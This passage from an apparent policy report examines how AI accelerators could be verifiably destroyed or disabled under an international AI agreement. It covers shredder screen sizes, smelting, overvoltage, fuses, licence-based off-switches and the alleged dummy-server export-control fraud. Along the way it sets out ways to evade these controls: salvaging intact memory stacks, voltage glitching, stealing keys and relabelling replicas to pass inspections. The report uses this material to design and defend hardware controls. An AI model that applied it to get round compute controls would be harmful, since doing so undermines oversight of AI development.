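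Under the draft, a device is destroyed only if a laboratory cannot recover its data and nobody can use it for storage again. The second condition is closer to what an AI agreement needs, but it concerns storage rather than calculation. The final version, which NIST published in September 2025, does not help with dimensions either. It replaced nearly all the technical detail in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* with advice that organisations follow the industry standard IEEE 2883, the NSA's specifications or another standard they have approved. A treaty drafter looking for a number would therefore have to turn to the NSA, which provides a list of machines. China is unlikely to accept a list that an American intelligence agency can change every three months.

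ISO/IEC 21964, an international standard that began as a German one, would be easier for both sides to accept. The standard, *Information technology — Destruction of data carriers* (2018), defines safe destruction as making the information impossible to reproduce, or possible only with considerable staff, resources and time. Like the test for salvage, this definition considers the effort required, but for reading data rather than recovering a working part.

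The standard has seven security levels for each type of data carrier, and class E covers electronic ones such as memory sticks and solid-state drives. *Electronic Data (E)*, Falcone's summary for the shredder maker SEM, lists the requirements. At E-1 the device only has to be mechanically or electronically inoperable, and at E-2 it has to be split. An accelerator with a smashed connector could meet E-1, and one sawn in half could meet E-2 with most of its memory stacks intact. From E-3 upwards, the standard limits the area of the fragments. The last two columns of the table apply these limits to an H100, whose HBM stacks each cover about 110 mm².

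| Level | Largest fragment | Share of an HBM stack that fits | Transistors in a fragment of the processor die |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-3 | 160 mm² | All of it | 16 billion |
| E-4 | 30 mm² | 27% | 2.9 billion |
| E-5 | 10 mm² | 9% | 980 million |
| E-6 | 1 mm² | 1% | 98 million |
| E-7 | 0.5 mm² | 0.5% | 49 million |

According to Falcone, E-3 suits particularly sensitive, confidential and personal data, and reproducing that data from the fragments would take special equipment and maximum effort. A shredder that meets E-3 can release a whole HBM stack, but the stack would have lost its data when the power went off, so this isn't a mistake in the standard.

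The limits may also allow larger pieces than they suggest. For paper, film and optical discs, ISO/IEC allows 10% of the material to exceed the limit at most levels. The oversize pieces can reach 480 mm² where the limit is 160 mm², and 90 mm² where it is 30 mm². If the same tolerance applies to electronic devices, a tenth of the output at E-4 could be pieces up to four fifths the size of an HBM stack. That might be acceptable for destroying data, since a thief is unlikely to find the right fragment, but salvagers can pick out the best pieces. An annex should therefore set a maximum size that no fragment may exceed.

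Mixing the debris is another precaution that helps protect data but does not prevent salvage. The NSA tells operators to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix what remains, and ISO/IEC lets operators raise a batch's security level by mixing and compacting it under controlled conditions. Mixing makes it harder to find all the pieces of one drive, but an intact HBM stack is worth the same whichever accelerator it came from.

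### Why a fragment of a processor cannot work

An H100's processor die has an area of 814 mm² and 80 billion transistors. Each 2 mm square covers 4 mm², so the number of fragments is

814 / 4 ≈ 204

and each contains

80 billion / 204 ≈ 390 million transistors.

That is more than a whole desktop processor had in 2006, but it doesn't mean somebody could put a fragment to use. A fragment of an H100 is an arbitrary piece of a much larger design, while the 2006 processor was a complete design with its own connections for power and data.

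Each of the die's 144 computing blocks covers less than 5.7 mm², the die's area divided by 144, because the blocks share the die with cache memory and other circuits. A 2 mm square fragment will normally contain parts of several blocks or of other circuits. It might by chance contain nearly all of one block, but even a complete block can't do anything by itself. It receives its instructions from scheduling circuits elsewhere on the die, its timing signals from clock circuits, and its data through a shared cache and memory connections near the die's edge. If a salvager attached new power and data lines to the fragment, most of them would lead to wires that end at a broken edge.

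A processor has many layers of copper wiring above its transistors, with thin insulation between them. A machine that tears through these layers can smear copper from one to the next along the fragment's edge, causing short circuits. It also starts cracks in the silicon, which tend to grow when the fragment heats up.

Rejoining the fragments is no more promising. Cutting the die into 2 mm squares takes about 750 mm of cuts. If one layer has parallel wires every 100 nanometres, half the cuts cross them and sever nearly 4 million wires in that layer alone. The salvager would have to align and reconnect them across gaps where the knives removed or crushed a strip far wider than a wire. Nobody has a tool for this, and developing one would cost far more than a new die.

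The fragments don't need to be as small as 2 mm to make the processor unusable. A die broken into four would fail for the same reasons, because an H100 can work without some of its computing blocks but not without its connections, clock or internal wiring. Breaking every die right across is enough to prevent anyone from reusing the processor. Smaller fragments matter more for secrecy, because someone with a microscope can still read parts of the chip's design from larger ones.

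### The memory stack sets the screen size

Any screen that is supposed to prevent salvage also has to hold back the HBM stacks, which are much smaller than a processor die.

A 10 by 11 mm stack passes easily through the 20 mm holes in a recycling shredder's screen. It can also come out attached to a piece of interposer and some broken processor die, which a salvager can trim away.

A simple model gives an idea of how many stacks the knives would miss. Suppose that the machine cuts each package along a square grid with lines *s* millimetres apart, and that the grid lands at random but parallel to the edges of the stacks. The share of stacks that no line crosses is

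(1 − 10/*s*)(1 − 11/*s*)

for spacings of 11 mm or more. At 20 mm this is 0.5 × 0.45, or 22.5%, which is about one stack per H100. If the packages enter at random angles, the share falls to about 11%, because a stack lying diagonally is harder to miss. At spacings of 11 mm or less, no stack escapes if it lies parallel to the grid.

Even at 11%, shredding a million H100s would leave about 570,000 stacks without a cut through them. Most would probably be useless, because shredders also tear and bend, and the dies in a stack are thin enough to crack under much gentler treatment. But if one in ten still worked, the host would have 57,000 working stacks, enough for about 7,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The one in ten is only an illustration, because nobody has published a test of HBM stacks that have been through a shredder.

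The shape of the holes matters as well as their size. A flat part can slip through a hole end-on, so whether it fits depends on its narrower side. A 10 mm wide stack needs a round hole slightly more than 10 mm across, but it can pass diagonally through a square hole with sides of about 7.6 mm, because a square's diagonal is about 1.4 times its side. A 20 mm square hole has a diagonal of 28 mm, so it would let through a bare H100 processor die, which is at most 26 mm wide, if one came loose in one piece. A slot only 1 mm wide lets a whole stack through on its edge. An annex that specified "a 10 mm screen" without giving the shape of the holes would therefore leave a large loophole.

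Older stacks are narrower. HBM2, used in Nvidia's 2017 V100 accelerators, is a little under 8 mm wide, so a screen needs round holes smaller than about 7.7 mm or square holes smaller than about 6 mm to hold it back. The holes should be small enough to stop the narrowest stack on the register.

These sizes stop a complete stack, but one with a chipped edge could pass through. A screen limits the width of a fragment but not its length, so a long strip can drop through end-on. The next table gives the largest strip of a 10 by 11 mm stack that can pass through round holes of different sizes.

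| Hole diameter | Largest piece of the stack that passes | Share of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | Whole stack | 100% |
| 8 mm | 8 by 11 mm | 80% |
| 5 mm | 5 by 11 mm | 50% |
| 2.5 mm | 2.5 by 11 mm | 25% |
| 2 mm | 2 by 11 mm | 20% |

A strip containing half of a memory stack, which can pass through a 5 mm screen, is very unlikely to work. The vertical connections that link the stack's dies run through a band near the middle, and data enters and leaves through the bottom die. A strip from one side therefore has memory cells but no way to reach them. A strip from the middle keeps many of the connections but loses most of the cells, and it has torn wiring along both long edges, in eight or more layers. A strip with a quarter of the stack or less is even less likely to work, but guaranteeing strips that small requires a screen with 2.5 mm holes.

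The calculation gives a size close to the NSA's old figure of 2 mm, though by a different method. But the NSA specified the edge length of the particles, and a screen with 2 mm holes lets longer pieces through. Annex drafters could require a 2 mm round screen and also set a maximum fragment length, which inspectors could check by sieving and measuring samples of the output. If a salvage trial on fragments from a 5 mm screen recovered nothing, the drafters could relax the requirement, which would make the work faster and cheaper.

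The equipment will also get worse with use. ISO/IEC tells users to keep checking particle size, because worn or damaged cutting tools can reduce security. Glass fibre and silicon are abrasive, and a screen can tear or its holes can widen. Inspectors would learn little about a disintegrator's performance after 100,000 accelerators from a certificate that it met the limit when new. The same standard lets manufacturers test their own machines, which an agreement between rivals should not allow.

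### Titan and Sierra

Two American supercomputers have gone through shredders at the end of their lives, and both were full of Nvidia GPUs.

Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, shut down in August 2019 after seven years. Its 200 cabinets filled a 9,000-square-foot room. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which ran it, a contractor spent three days draining more than 10,000 pounds of refrigerant. Eight employees of Cray, the manufacturer, then spent 23 days packing 430,000 pounds (about 195 tonnes) of equipment onto pallets and into crates. Fifteen trucks carried it nearly 1,000 miles to a recycling plant in Dallas.

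Workers there took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the contents. Special machines shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs so that refiners could extract the gold and platinum, which brought in a small profit. The 23 days cover only the removal. The recycler, Regency Technologies, treats its methods as confidential, and there is no public figure for fragment size or shredding time.

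Some of Titan's parts survived. Craig Webb, who managed Cray's recycling programme, said the memory was the only component sold for reuse. Cray also sent some of the GPUs to another supercomputer as spares. It didn't sell the rest because their custom packaging made resale difficult and the labour needed to isolate each GPU would have cost too much. An agreement would treat the memory sales and the spare GPUs as violations unless the inspectorate had approved them. Leaving the other GPUs unsold was sensible for an ordinary recycler, but a state cut off from supply might find the labour worth paying for.

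Webb also recalled a customer in India that had buried an old Cray system. An annex on accelerators should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on burial, because someone could dig the chips up.

Sierra's hardware was closer than Titan's to the accelerators that an agreement would cover. Its V100 GPUs had HBM stacks mounted beside a large processor die, as today's accelerators do, while Titan's GPUs dated from before Nvidia adopted HBM. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used Sierra for about seven years to run classified simulations of nuclear weapons. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* reports that the laboratory shut it down in October 2025. Sierra had 240 racks and still ranked 23rd in the world, but its replacement was about 19 times as fast, and IBM and Nvidia no longer made its chips.

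SlashGear, relaying an account in Wired, reports that staff removed the lithium-ion batteries by hand. The system boards and processors then went through an industrial shredder, while the flash memory was reduced to powder. The account omits the number of GPUs, the size of the fragments and how long the process took.

Livermore had nuclear secrets to protect, so it made sense to destroy flash memory most thoroughly, because flash keeps its data without power. For an AI agreement, the priorities would be nearly the reverse, with the processors and HBM stacks first and the flash memory last. If Livermore's shredder produced pieces several centimetres across, some of Sierra's HBM stacks may have come out whole, which would not have mattered for protecting secrets.

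Sierra is a useful precedent mainly because it shows that a government was willing to shred a supercomputer's worth of working GPUs and that standard industrial equipment could handle them. But the laboratory owned the machine, wanted it destroyed and answered only to its own government. It had nothing to gain by holding GPUs back or substituting broken ones, so nobody had to design a procedure to detect either. No foreign inspectors attended, and Livermore seems very unlikely to have let them in, given what Sierra had been used for.

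## Melting, electrical damage and permanent lock-outs

An inspector can sieve and measure the fragments a shredder leaves, but methods that don't cut the chip often leave nothing to measure. A furnace can turn an accelerator into metal and slag, but an accelerator damaged by a voltage surge or locked by a cancelled licence may look new. For each method, the annex's drafters would need to know whether a salvager could undo it and whether an inspector could tell that it had been used.

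### Heat frees parts before it ruins them

The materials in an accelerator fail at very different temperatures. The figures below are approximate, and some depend on the alloy, the resin and the time in the oven.

| Temperature | What happens | What a salvager could still use |
|---|---|---|
| 220 °C | Common lead-free solder melts | The whole package |
| 300 to 400 °C | Resins and laminates break down | Possibly dies and HBM stacks, now easier to separate |
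| Above 400 °C | Wiring and insulation on the dies start to degrade | Less and less as time passes |
| 1,000 °C | Transistors lose their structure | Metals only |
| 1,085 °C | Copper melts | Metals only |
| 1,414 °C | Silicon melts | Metals only |

Brief exposure to soldering temperatures does an accelerator no lasting harm, because every package was soldered to its module in an oven at the factory. Heat up to about 400 °C may even help a salvager, because the solder melts and releases the package, and the resin around the memory stacks softens and then chars. An annex that let hosts bake their accelerators at 300 °C could therefore make the parts easier to salvage.

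Fire damage is misleading for the same reason. In a burnt server, the connectors melt and the boards turn black, but each package sits against a heavy metal heat sink and may have stayed cool enough to still work.

The NSA accepts burning at more than 500 °C as a way to destroy storage devices. An hour at that temperature would probably ruin a processor die too, since chipmakers keep a die below about 400 °C once its copper wiring is in place. But the silicon stays solid, so the die can come out of the ash in one piece. An inspector can't tell by eye whether the die spent an hour at 500 °C or five minutes at 350 °C, so they would need temperature sensors inside the load and laboratory tests on samples.

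Heating a chip to 1,000 °C for an hour permanently destroys its transistors. Transistors work because chipmakers put small amounts of other elements, called dopants, at exact spots in the silicon. Dopants hardly move at 500 °C, but in an hour at 1,000 °C, boron, a common dopant, spreads by roughly 75 nanometres, and at 1,250 °C by about a micrometre. Neighbouring transistors in an H100 are only about 50 nanometres apart, so the boron spreads from one into the next, and nobody can move it back.

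Melting the silicon takes little energy. An H100's processor die weighs about 1.5 grams, and heating and melting it takes about 4.5 kilojoules, which the H100 module uses in under seven seconds at full power. Keeping a whole furnace above silicon's melting point of 1,414 °C is harder, but destroying the chip doesn't require it.

### What a copper smelter does to a circuit board

Copper smelters already process large quantities of circuit boards to recover their copper and gold. Boliden's *One of the largest recycler of electronic material* puts the capacity of the company's Rönnskär smelter in Sweden at 120,000 tonnes of electrical material a year. Workers there sample and shred the material, then melt it in a tilted, rotating cylinder called a Kaldo furnace.

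Umicore in Belgium and Aurubis in Germany use a different furnace, the ISASMELT. *Extraction and Recovery of Critical Metals from Electronic Waste Using ISASMELT™ Technology* describes how it handles boards and what happens to the metal afterwards:

1. Operators blow shredded boards, air and oxygen through a lance into a molten bath, which the paper models at 1,250 °C. The plastics burn. Iron and aluminium oxidise and join the slag, a layer of molten oxides that floats on the metal. Zinc and some of the lead leave as fumes. The copper sinks and takes the gold and silver with it.
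2. Operators oxidise this "black copper" to remove most of the remaining iron, zinc, tin and lead.
3. Fire refining takes out leftover impurities and oxygen, and workers cast the copper into slabs called anodes.
4. An electric current dissolves the anodes and deposits pure copper on a second set of plates. Gold and silver don't dissolve. They fall to the bottom as a slime, which *Comparison of Life Cycle Environmental Impact between Two Processes for Silver Separation* (2022) puts at 0.2% to 1.0% of the anodes' mass.
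5. A precious-metals refinery treats the slime and separates the gold from the silver.

At 1,250 °C the bath is too cool to melt silicon, but silicon dissolves in molten copper and iron well below its own melting point. It also reacts with oxygen to form silica, which joins the slag. Copper slags of the kind surveyed in *Fayalitic Minerals and Slags Part I* (2025) contain about 35% silica. In a smelter that takes boards, nearly all of that silica would come from added sand and the boards' glass fibre. The few grams of silicon in an accelerator's dies would add very little. Umicore supplies its final slag for making concrete and strengthening dykes, so the silicon could end up there.

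With too little oxygen, more of the silicon stays in the metal rather than moving into the slag, but the circuits are destroyed either way. In *Metals Recovery from Artificial Ore in Case of Printed Circuit Boards* (2016), researchers melted boards in a plasma reactor and then remelted the metal, which split into an iron-rich layer containing most of the silicon and a copper-rich layer containing the silver.

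No one seems to have published a test that tracks whole dies through a smelter. Silicon is less dense than slag, so a die might float for a while under a layer of silica before it dissolved. While it floated, its copper wiring would already have melted and its dopants would be spreading.

When a plant adds boards at the converting step, the slag can contain gold and silver as well as 3% to 15% copper, according to *Fayalitic Minerals and Slags Part I*. *Supply security beyond mines and scrap recycling* (2024) explains that secondary copper plants return converting slag to the smelting furnace because it contains so much copper. Much of the gold in the slag should therefore go back through the furnace, where it can still end up in the metal.

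Smelting is about as irreversible as any method of destruction, but inspectors can verify it only by checking what goes into the furnace. Nobody can tell a melted accelerator from a melted phone, and commercial smelters mix both with other scrap. Smelters also shred boards before melting them, so someone could remove the best pieces before they reach the furnace. A small furnace used only for accelerators would be easier to monitor. The ISASMELT researchers smelted boards in batches of 80 to 120 kilograms at a pilot plant in Australia, so batches of that size are practical.

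### Why a voltage surge misses parts of the chip

A transistor's gate is an electrode that switches the current beneath it. An insulating layer roughly 2 nanometres thick separates the gate from that current. A processor's gates normally get about 0.8 volts, or 0.4 volts per nanometre of insulation. Raising this to 4 volts puts 2 volts across each nanometre, more than such layers can withstand. The voltage drives electrons through the insulation, which creates defects. When enough defects line up, current rushes along them and burns a permanent short circuit. A salvager can't repair the damage, because the layer lies beneath all the chip's wiring and one surge can break a great many gates.

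Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest delivering the surge from large capacitors on the module, which would charge during normal operation and discharge into critical parts of the chip if someone tampered with it. This needs no change to the processor die, so owners could add it to existing accelerators. They present it as a design option, without test results.

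The surge has to reach every part that matters, and an accelerator's power system makes that difficult. The module's voltage regulators convert the incoming supply into separate supplies for the processor's core, its memory connections and the HBM. Too much voltage at the module's input may burn out the regulators, which a repair shop can replace, without ever reaching the package. A surge on the processor's own supply may leave the memory stacks undamaged, because they draw power through other contacts. Protective circuits at the edges of the dies also divert sudden surges to ground. If one region of a die shorts, it lowers the voltage in neighbouring regions, which may then survive.

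The gaming card that a technician failed to repair had this kind of uneven damage. An H100 with a partly damaged die might still be useful, since it can run without some of its computing blocks.

Overvoltage damage isn't visible from outside the package. An inspector could try to start the accelerator, but one that doesn't start may only have a loose connection or a disabled regulator. Measuring the resistance between a supply contact and ground would reveal a short on that supply, but not whether the other supplies were damaged. A host could also fake the reading with a drop of solder on the module. To rely on overvoltage, inspectors would have to remove the packages and test each supply separately. Drilling through the dies and stacks would be quicker, and anyone could check the holes.

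### Pulses and chips that destroy themselves

An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics mainly by driving current through long wires, such as power and network cables, which pick up the pulse like antennas. An unplugged module has no long wires, and its heat sink and any metal case also shield it. No public results seem to exist for pulses fired at unplugged accelerators, so drafters have no survival rate to use. The damage would also be as hard to see as damage from a direct surge.

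Researchers have built chips that break themselves. In 2015, engineers at PARC, a Xerox research laboratory, demonstrated a chip on strained glass that shattered when a small heater warmed it. In 2017, a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology cracked thinned silicon in about 10 to 15 seconds with a polymer that swells above 80 °C. A busy accelerator can run close to that temperature, so the polymer design would need a different trigger. Neither group tested a large processor with memory stacks beside it.

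Petrie and Aarne list nanothermite as a more experimental option for accelerators. A small electrical pulse ignites this mixture on the chip's surface, and it burns very hot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists cracking the silicon and destroying the metal layers with heat among the possible responses to tampering. A charge placed over the processor die could still leave the HBM stacks next to it undamaged.

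The annex should also not use the term "self-destruction" without defining it. In *CODIC* (2021), a paper on memory design, self-destruction means that a DRAM chip erases its contents whenever it powers on, after which the chip works normally.

### Fuses, keys and off-switches

A lock-out leaves the silicon working but stops anyone from using it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include kill-switches.

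The simplest lock-out uses one-time fuses, tiny links on the die that a current permanently breaks. Antifuses do the reverse, connecting permanently when exposed to a high voltage. Chipmakers use both to store settings and keys. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip that has thousands or millions of antifuses spread across it and works only if they are in the right pattern. Setting off many of them at once would permanently disable the chip. Designers have to build this in from the start, so it doesn't help with existing accelerators.

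Breaking a fuse is irreversible, but an attacker may be able to bypass it by making another circuit ignore it. An attacker can also sometimes defeat start-up checks by disturbing the chip's supply voltage at exactly the right moment, so that the chip accepts software it should reject.

A host could instead delete something the accelerator needs, such as its calibration data or the key that unlocks its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip). However, Petrie and Aarne point out that attackers would need to obtain the working version of the firmware only once to unlock all their devices, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

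A licensed chip runs only while it has a recent licence signed with a regulator's private key, so the regulator can disable it by refusing to sign another. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes doing this in firmware, which would be quick to deploy. However, anyone who obtained the regulator's key could issue valid licences, and anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could install firmware that skips the check. An expired licence also may not stop the chip completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which GPUs drop to 1% of their normal performance.

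*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most ambitious design, which scatters thousands of small security blocks across the processor die, each controlling a simple but essential operation. Whenever the chip powers on, each block starts with an allowance of zero operations. The block produces a random number, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. A valid licence raises the allowance, each operation lowers it, and at zero the block stops. Each block needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

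Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage, and rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development. Even after a manufacturer starts work, Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in controls of this kind would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development.

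Petrie lists the permanent loss of every licensing key as an attack, because it would permanently disable all the chips. To prevent this, Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places. Parties that wanted to destroy chips might delete the keys on purpose. But they would then have to prove that no copy survived anywhere, and an inspector can't confirm that by watching someone erase a disk.

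### Repairing one chip and repairing a hundred thousand

A well-equipped laboratory can rewire a finished chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and adds material on a microscopic scale. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a survey of the field, puts the time at hours to several days. If bypassing a fuse took one edit of 8 to 72 hours, a spy agency could easily spare the time for a single accelerator, but a hundred thousand would take between 90 and 820 years of machine time. A state could buy more machines, but each additional chip would cost about as much as the one before.

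Thousands of security blocks make it far harder. Petrie expects that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. With 10,000 blocks, that means more than 5,000 edits. At an hour each they would take about seven months per chip. If every edit had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all 5,000 worked would be

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%

so the laboratory would ruin about 150 chips for each one it unlocked. The features on recent chips are also smaller than most ion-beam tools can resolve.

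Keys and firmware don't have this protection. Stealing a key might cost more than editing one chip, but the key then unlocks every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to sign together. That limits the loss from one theft, but attackers still don't have to pay again for each chip. For nation-states, Ansari considers supply-chain tampering a more serious threat than laboratory edits, because a backdoor added in the design or at the factory would spread through an entire production run. A state that makes its own accelerators could put one in before the agreement began.

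After overvoltage, a salvager would look for parts that still work instead of repairing damaged ones, because testing is much easier to do in bulk than microscopic repair. A hundred thousand H100s contain 500,000 memory stacks. If the surges missed one stack in ten, 50,000 would still work, and the salvager would only have to find and remove them.

### A first step or a substitute

Shredding a large stock takes time, and accelerators waiting to be shredded still work and are worth stealing. Unplugging them would be a sensible first step. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that AI chips can't operate without racks, cooling and network equipment, so a host can show that they are idle by stacking them on a table, and a camera is enough to check this. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar rule from the MIRI draft, under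 which hardware that inspectors can't otherwise verify stays switched off while they keep checking it. Either measure is quick to reverse, which may suit parties that are still negotiating but also helps a host that decides to cheat.

An electrical surge or an expired licence would make stolen accelerators less useful to the thief. After a surge, a chip can no longer run a test to show that it was genuine, so inspectors should finish any such tests before the host damages anything.

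A lock-out that replaces shredding has to meet a much higher standard, because the host keeps the accelerators, has a state's resources and may have years to work on them. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion, and treats a government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat even the best sealed enclosures available now, at an unknown cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also warns that some electronic safeguards stop working without power. This is a problem for chips in storage. Inspectors would therefore have to keep guarding locked accelerators for as long as the agreement lasted.

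Whether to destroy accelerators or lock them depends on whether the parties will ever want to use them again. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips would lengthen the "breakout time", the time a group needs to create superintelligence once it starts trying. But they doubt that this is worth losing all use of AI chips, since they consider monitoring feasible. Parties that agree with them could lock surplus accelerators and keep monitoring them. Parties that want the longer breakout time need to shred or smelt the chips, because a lock-out adds only as much delay as it takes to unlock them. To prevent confusion, an annex could count locked accelerators as working until their dies and memory stacks are in pieces.

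### The methods compared

The table assumes that operators carry out each method as described and that nobody swaps or removes accelerators beforehand.

| Method | Parts destroyed | Parts that may survive | What an inspector can see | Metal recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat press | Connectors, some dies | Dies and HBM stacks under even pressure | Bent hardware, but not cracks inside | High |
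| Drill through every die and stack | Processor dies and HBM stacks | Parts on the module | Holes, which are easy to count | High |
| Shear shredder | Modules, most processor dies | Whole HBM stacks | Size of the strips | High |
| Hammer mill | Most dies and stacks | Small parts that fall through the grate early | Size of the fragments | High, with some lost as dust |
| Disintegrator with a 2 mm screen | All dies and stacks | Nothing usable | Size of the fragments, by sieving | Fairly high, with more dust |
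| Grinder | All dies and stacks | Nothing usable | Powder | Lower unless operators capture the dust |
| Oven at 220 to 400 °C | Solder joints, resin | Processor dies and HBM stacks | Charring, which proves little | High |
| Incineration above 500 °C | Probably all dies and stacks | Dies that stayed cooler than the furnace | Ash and whole dies, so temperature records matter | Partial, from the ash |
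| Copper smelter | Everything | Nothing | What enters the furnace | High for copper, gold and silver; aluminium goes to slag |
| Overvoltage | Circuits that the surge reaches | HBM stacks, parts of the processor die | Nothing without electrical tests | Unaffected |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Uncertain | Possibly everything | Nothing without electrical tests | Unaffected |
| Built-in destructive charge | The die beneath it, if it works | HBM stacks beside it | Possibly burns or cracks, once the package is open | Mostly unaffected |
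| Fuses and antifuses | Only the fuses or antifuses | All other circuits | That the chip doesn't run | Unaffected |
| Revoked licence or off-switch | Nothing | Everything | That the chip doesn't run | Unaffected |

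## Checking that the chips to be destroyed are the real ones

Inspectors can test a shredder by feeding it a few accelerators they know to be genuine and sieving the fragments. After that, they only have to watch one machine in one room. The accelerators are harder to check because they arrive by the thousand from the host's own warehouses, each hidden under a heat sink, and shredding destroys most of the evidence of what they were. A host that wants to cheat will therefore probably swap the accelerators for other hardware rather than tamper with the shredder.

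If the host hands over substitutes for destruction, it keeps working accelerators that are listed as destroyed in the register and on a signed certificate. These accelerators are as well hidden as chips that inspectors never counted.

The host could substitute something for the real chips in several ways, depending on what it wants to keep. It could hand over a replica made of a board and heat sink with no processor inside, and keep a complete accelerator. It could hand over a genuine package that failed in service or at the factory, which looks perfect from outside. A country that makes its own accelerators has a steady supply of these. If 60% of its dies work, the factory rejects two for every three it can use. The host could also relabel a cheaper model, such as the H20, which costs roughly $14,000 less than an H100. Or it could remove some of the HBM stacks from real modules before handing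 them over.

### The dummy servers

A US prosecution that became public in March 2026 involves a very large number of replicas. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that two men at a server maker and an outside broker arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Many of the servers contained Nvidia accelerators, and the men allegedly sent large quantities on to China without the required US licences. The maker, Super Micro Computer, is not a defendant and says that the men deceived it too.

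The maker's compliance team wanted to see the servers. After the real ones had left for China, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which the Department of Justice describes as non-working physical replicas. The team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

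Prosecutors say that some of the same replicas were used again in December 2025 for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and another man allegedly unboxed them, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the maker's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. According to the allegations reported by EconoTimes, Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, one defendant also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases so that the buyer seemed to have enough data-centre space.

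Most of this remains unproven. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea doesn't establish every detail in the indictment. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, is still at large.

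If the account is right, it shows why labels are almost useless against substitution by the owner. The owner can move the genuine sticker to a fake, whereas a thief would have to invent or copy a serial number. The number then matches the purchase records, and Asia Times reports that the relabelled stock could pass routine visual checks for this reason. Labels can also hide real chips. In a separate case in Houston, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the name of a nonexistent brand.

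Counting the servers is no better at detecting replicas, but switching on a random sample can reveal them. If half of the 2,107 servers had been replicas, the chance of picking ten at random and finding no replicas would have been less than one in a thousand.

The evidence applies only partly to an AI agreement. These replicas had to convince people who looked at boxes, and they would presumably have failed as soon as someone plugged one in. Even so, the alleged scheme, run by a few people for profit, seems to have got past at least one audit. A state could afford much better replicas.

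### What inspectors can learn from a chip that is switched off

Serial numbers are still worth recording. Manufacturers' records show which model each number belongs to and where it was sold, and a duplicate number is a sign of fraud. If an accelerator whose number was recorded as destroyed later appears in a repair shop, inspectors know that somebody cheated. A number engraved on the package is harder to move to another chip than a sticker, although anyone with an engraving laser can copy it.

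Weighing and measuring every module is quick and exposes careless replicas, but it is a poor way to detect missing parts. An HBM stack has a volume of about 80 cubic millimetres, so it weighs roughly 0.2 grams. The five stacks of an H100 weigh about 1 gram together, and leftover thermal paste could make up that difference. A host could also match the weight of a whole processor package with a piece of metal.

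X-ray images show whether the parts are there. Solder, copper and the bumps under the dies show up well, but silicon is nearly transparent at the energies that pass through a package. Inspectors would therefore identify a die mainly by comparing its pattern of bumps with an image of a genuine package. This would expose a simple replica, which has no such pattern, but a better replica might use blank silicon with real bumps. To detect that, inspectors would need a three-dimensional scan fine enough to find the vertical connections inside each memory stack. Such a scan can take hours per package and also reveals design details that the maker wants to protect.

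The H100 package has six places for memory stacks, but only five hold memory in use. The sixth holds a filler. Inspectors therefore expect to see a filler, which makes it harder to tell from a quick image whether a host has swapped a working stack for a second one.

An X-ray also can't show whether a part works, so factory rejects would pass no matter how many times they were X-rayed. A die with a fatal flaw in one of its billions of transistors looks the same as a good one, and so does a die with half of its computing blocks switched off by fuses.

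### What a working chip can prove

Many recent accelerators contain a secret key. Nvidia stores one in each H100 at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip's identity, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. A replica can't produce the signature, and a recorded signature won't work again because the random number is new each time.

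The signature proves that somebody has access to the key at that moment, but not that the key is inside the module on the bench. A hidden cable or radio link could carry the random number to the real accelerator in another building and bring the signature back. The host could also have extracted the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because a copied key lets someone fake the report. A copied key would let the host fake this check too.

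The chipmaker is another weak point. If it is part of the host's own industry, it could have kept a copy of every key. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. They also list checking that a finished chip matches its published design as an unsolved research problem. Many older accelerators have no key.

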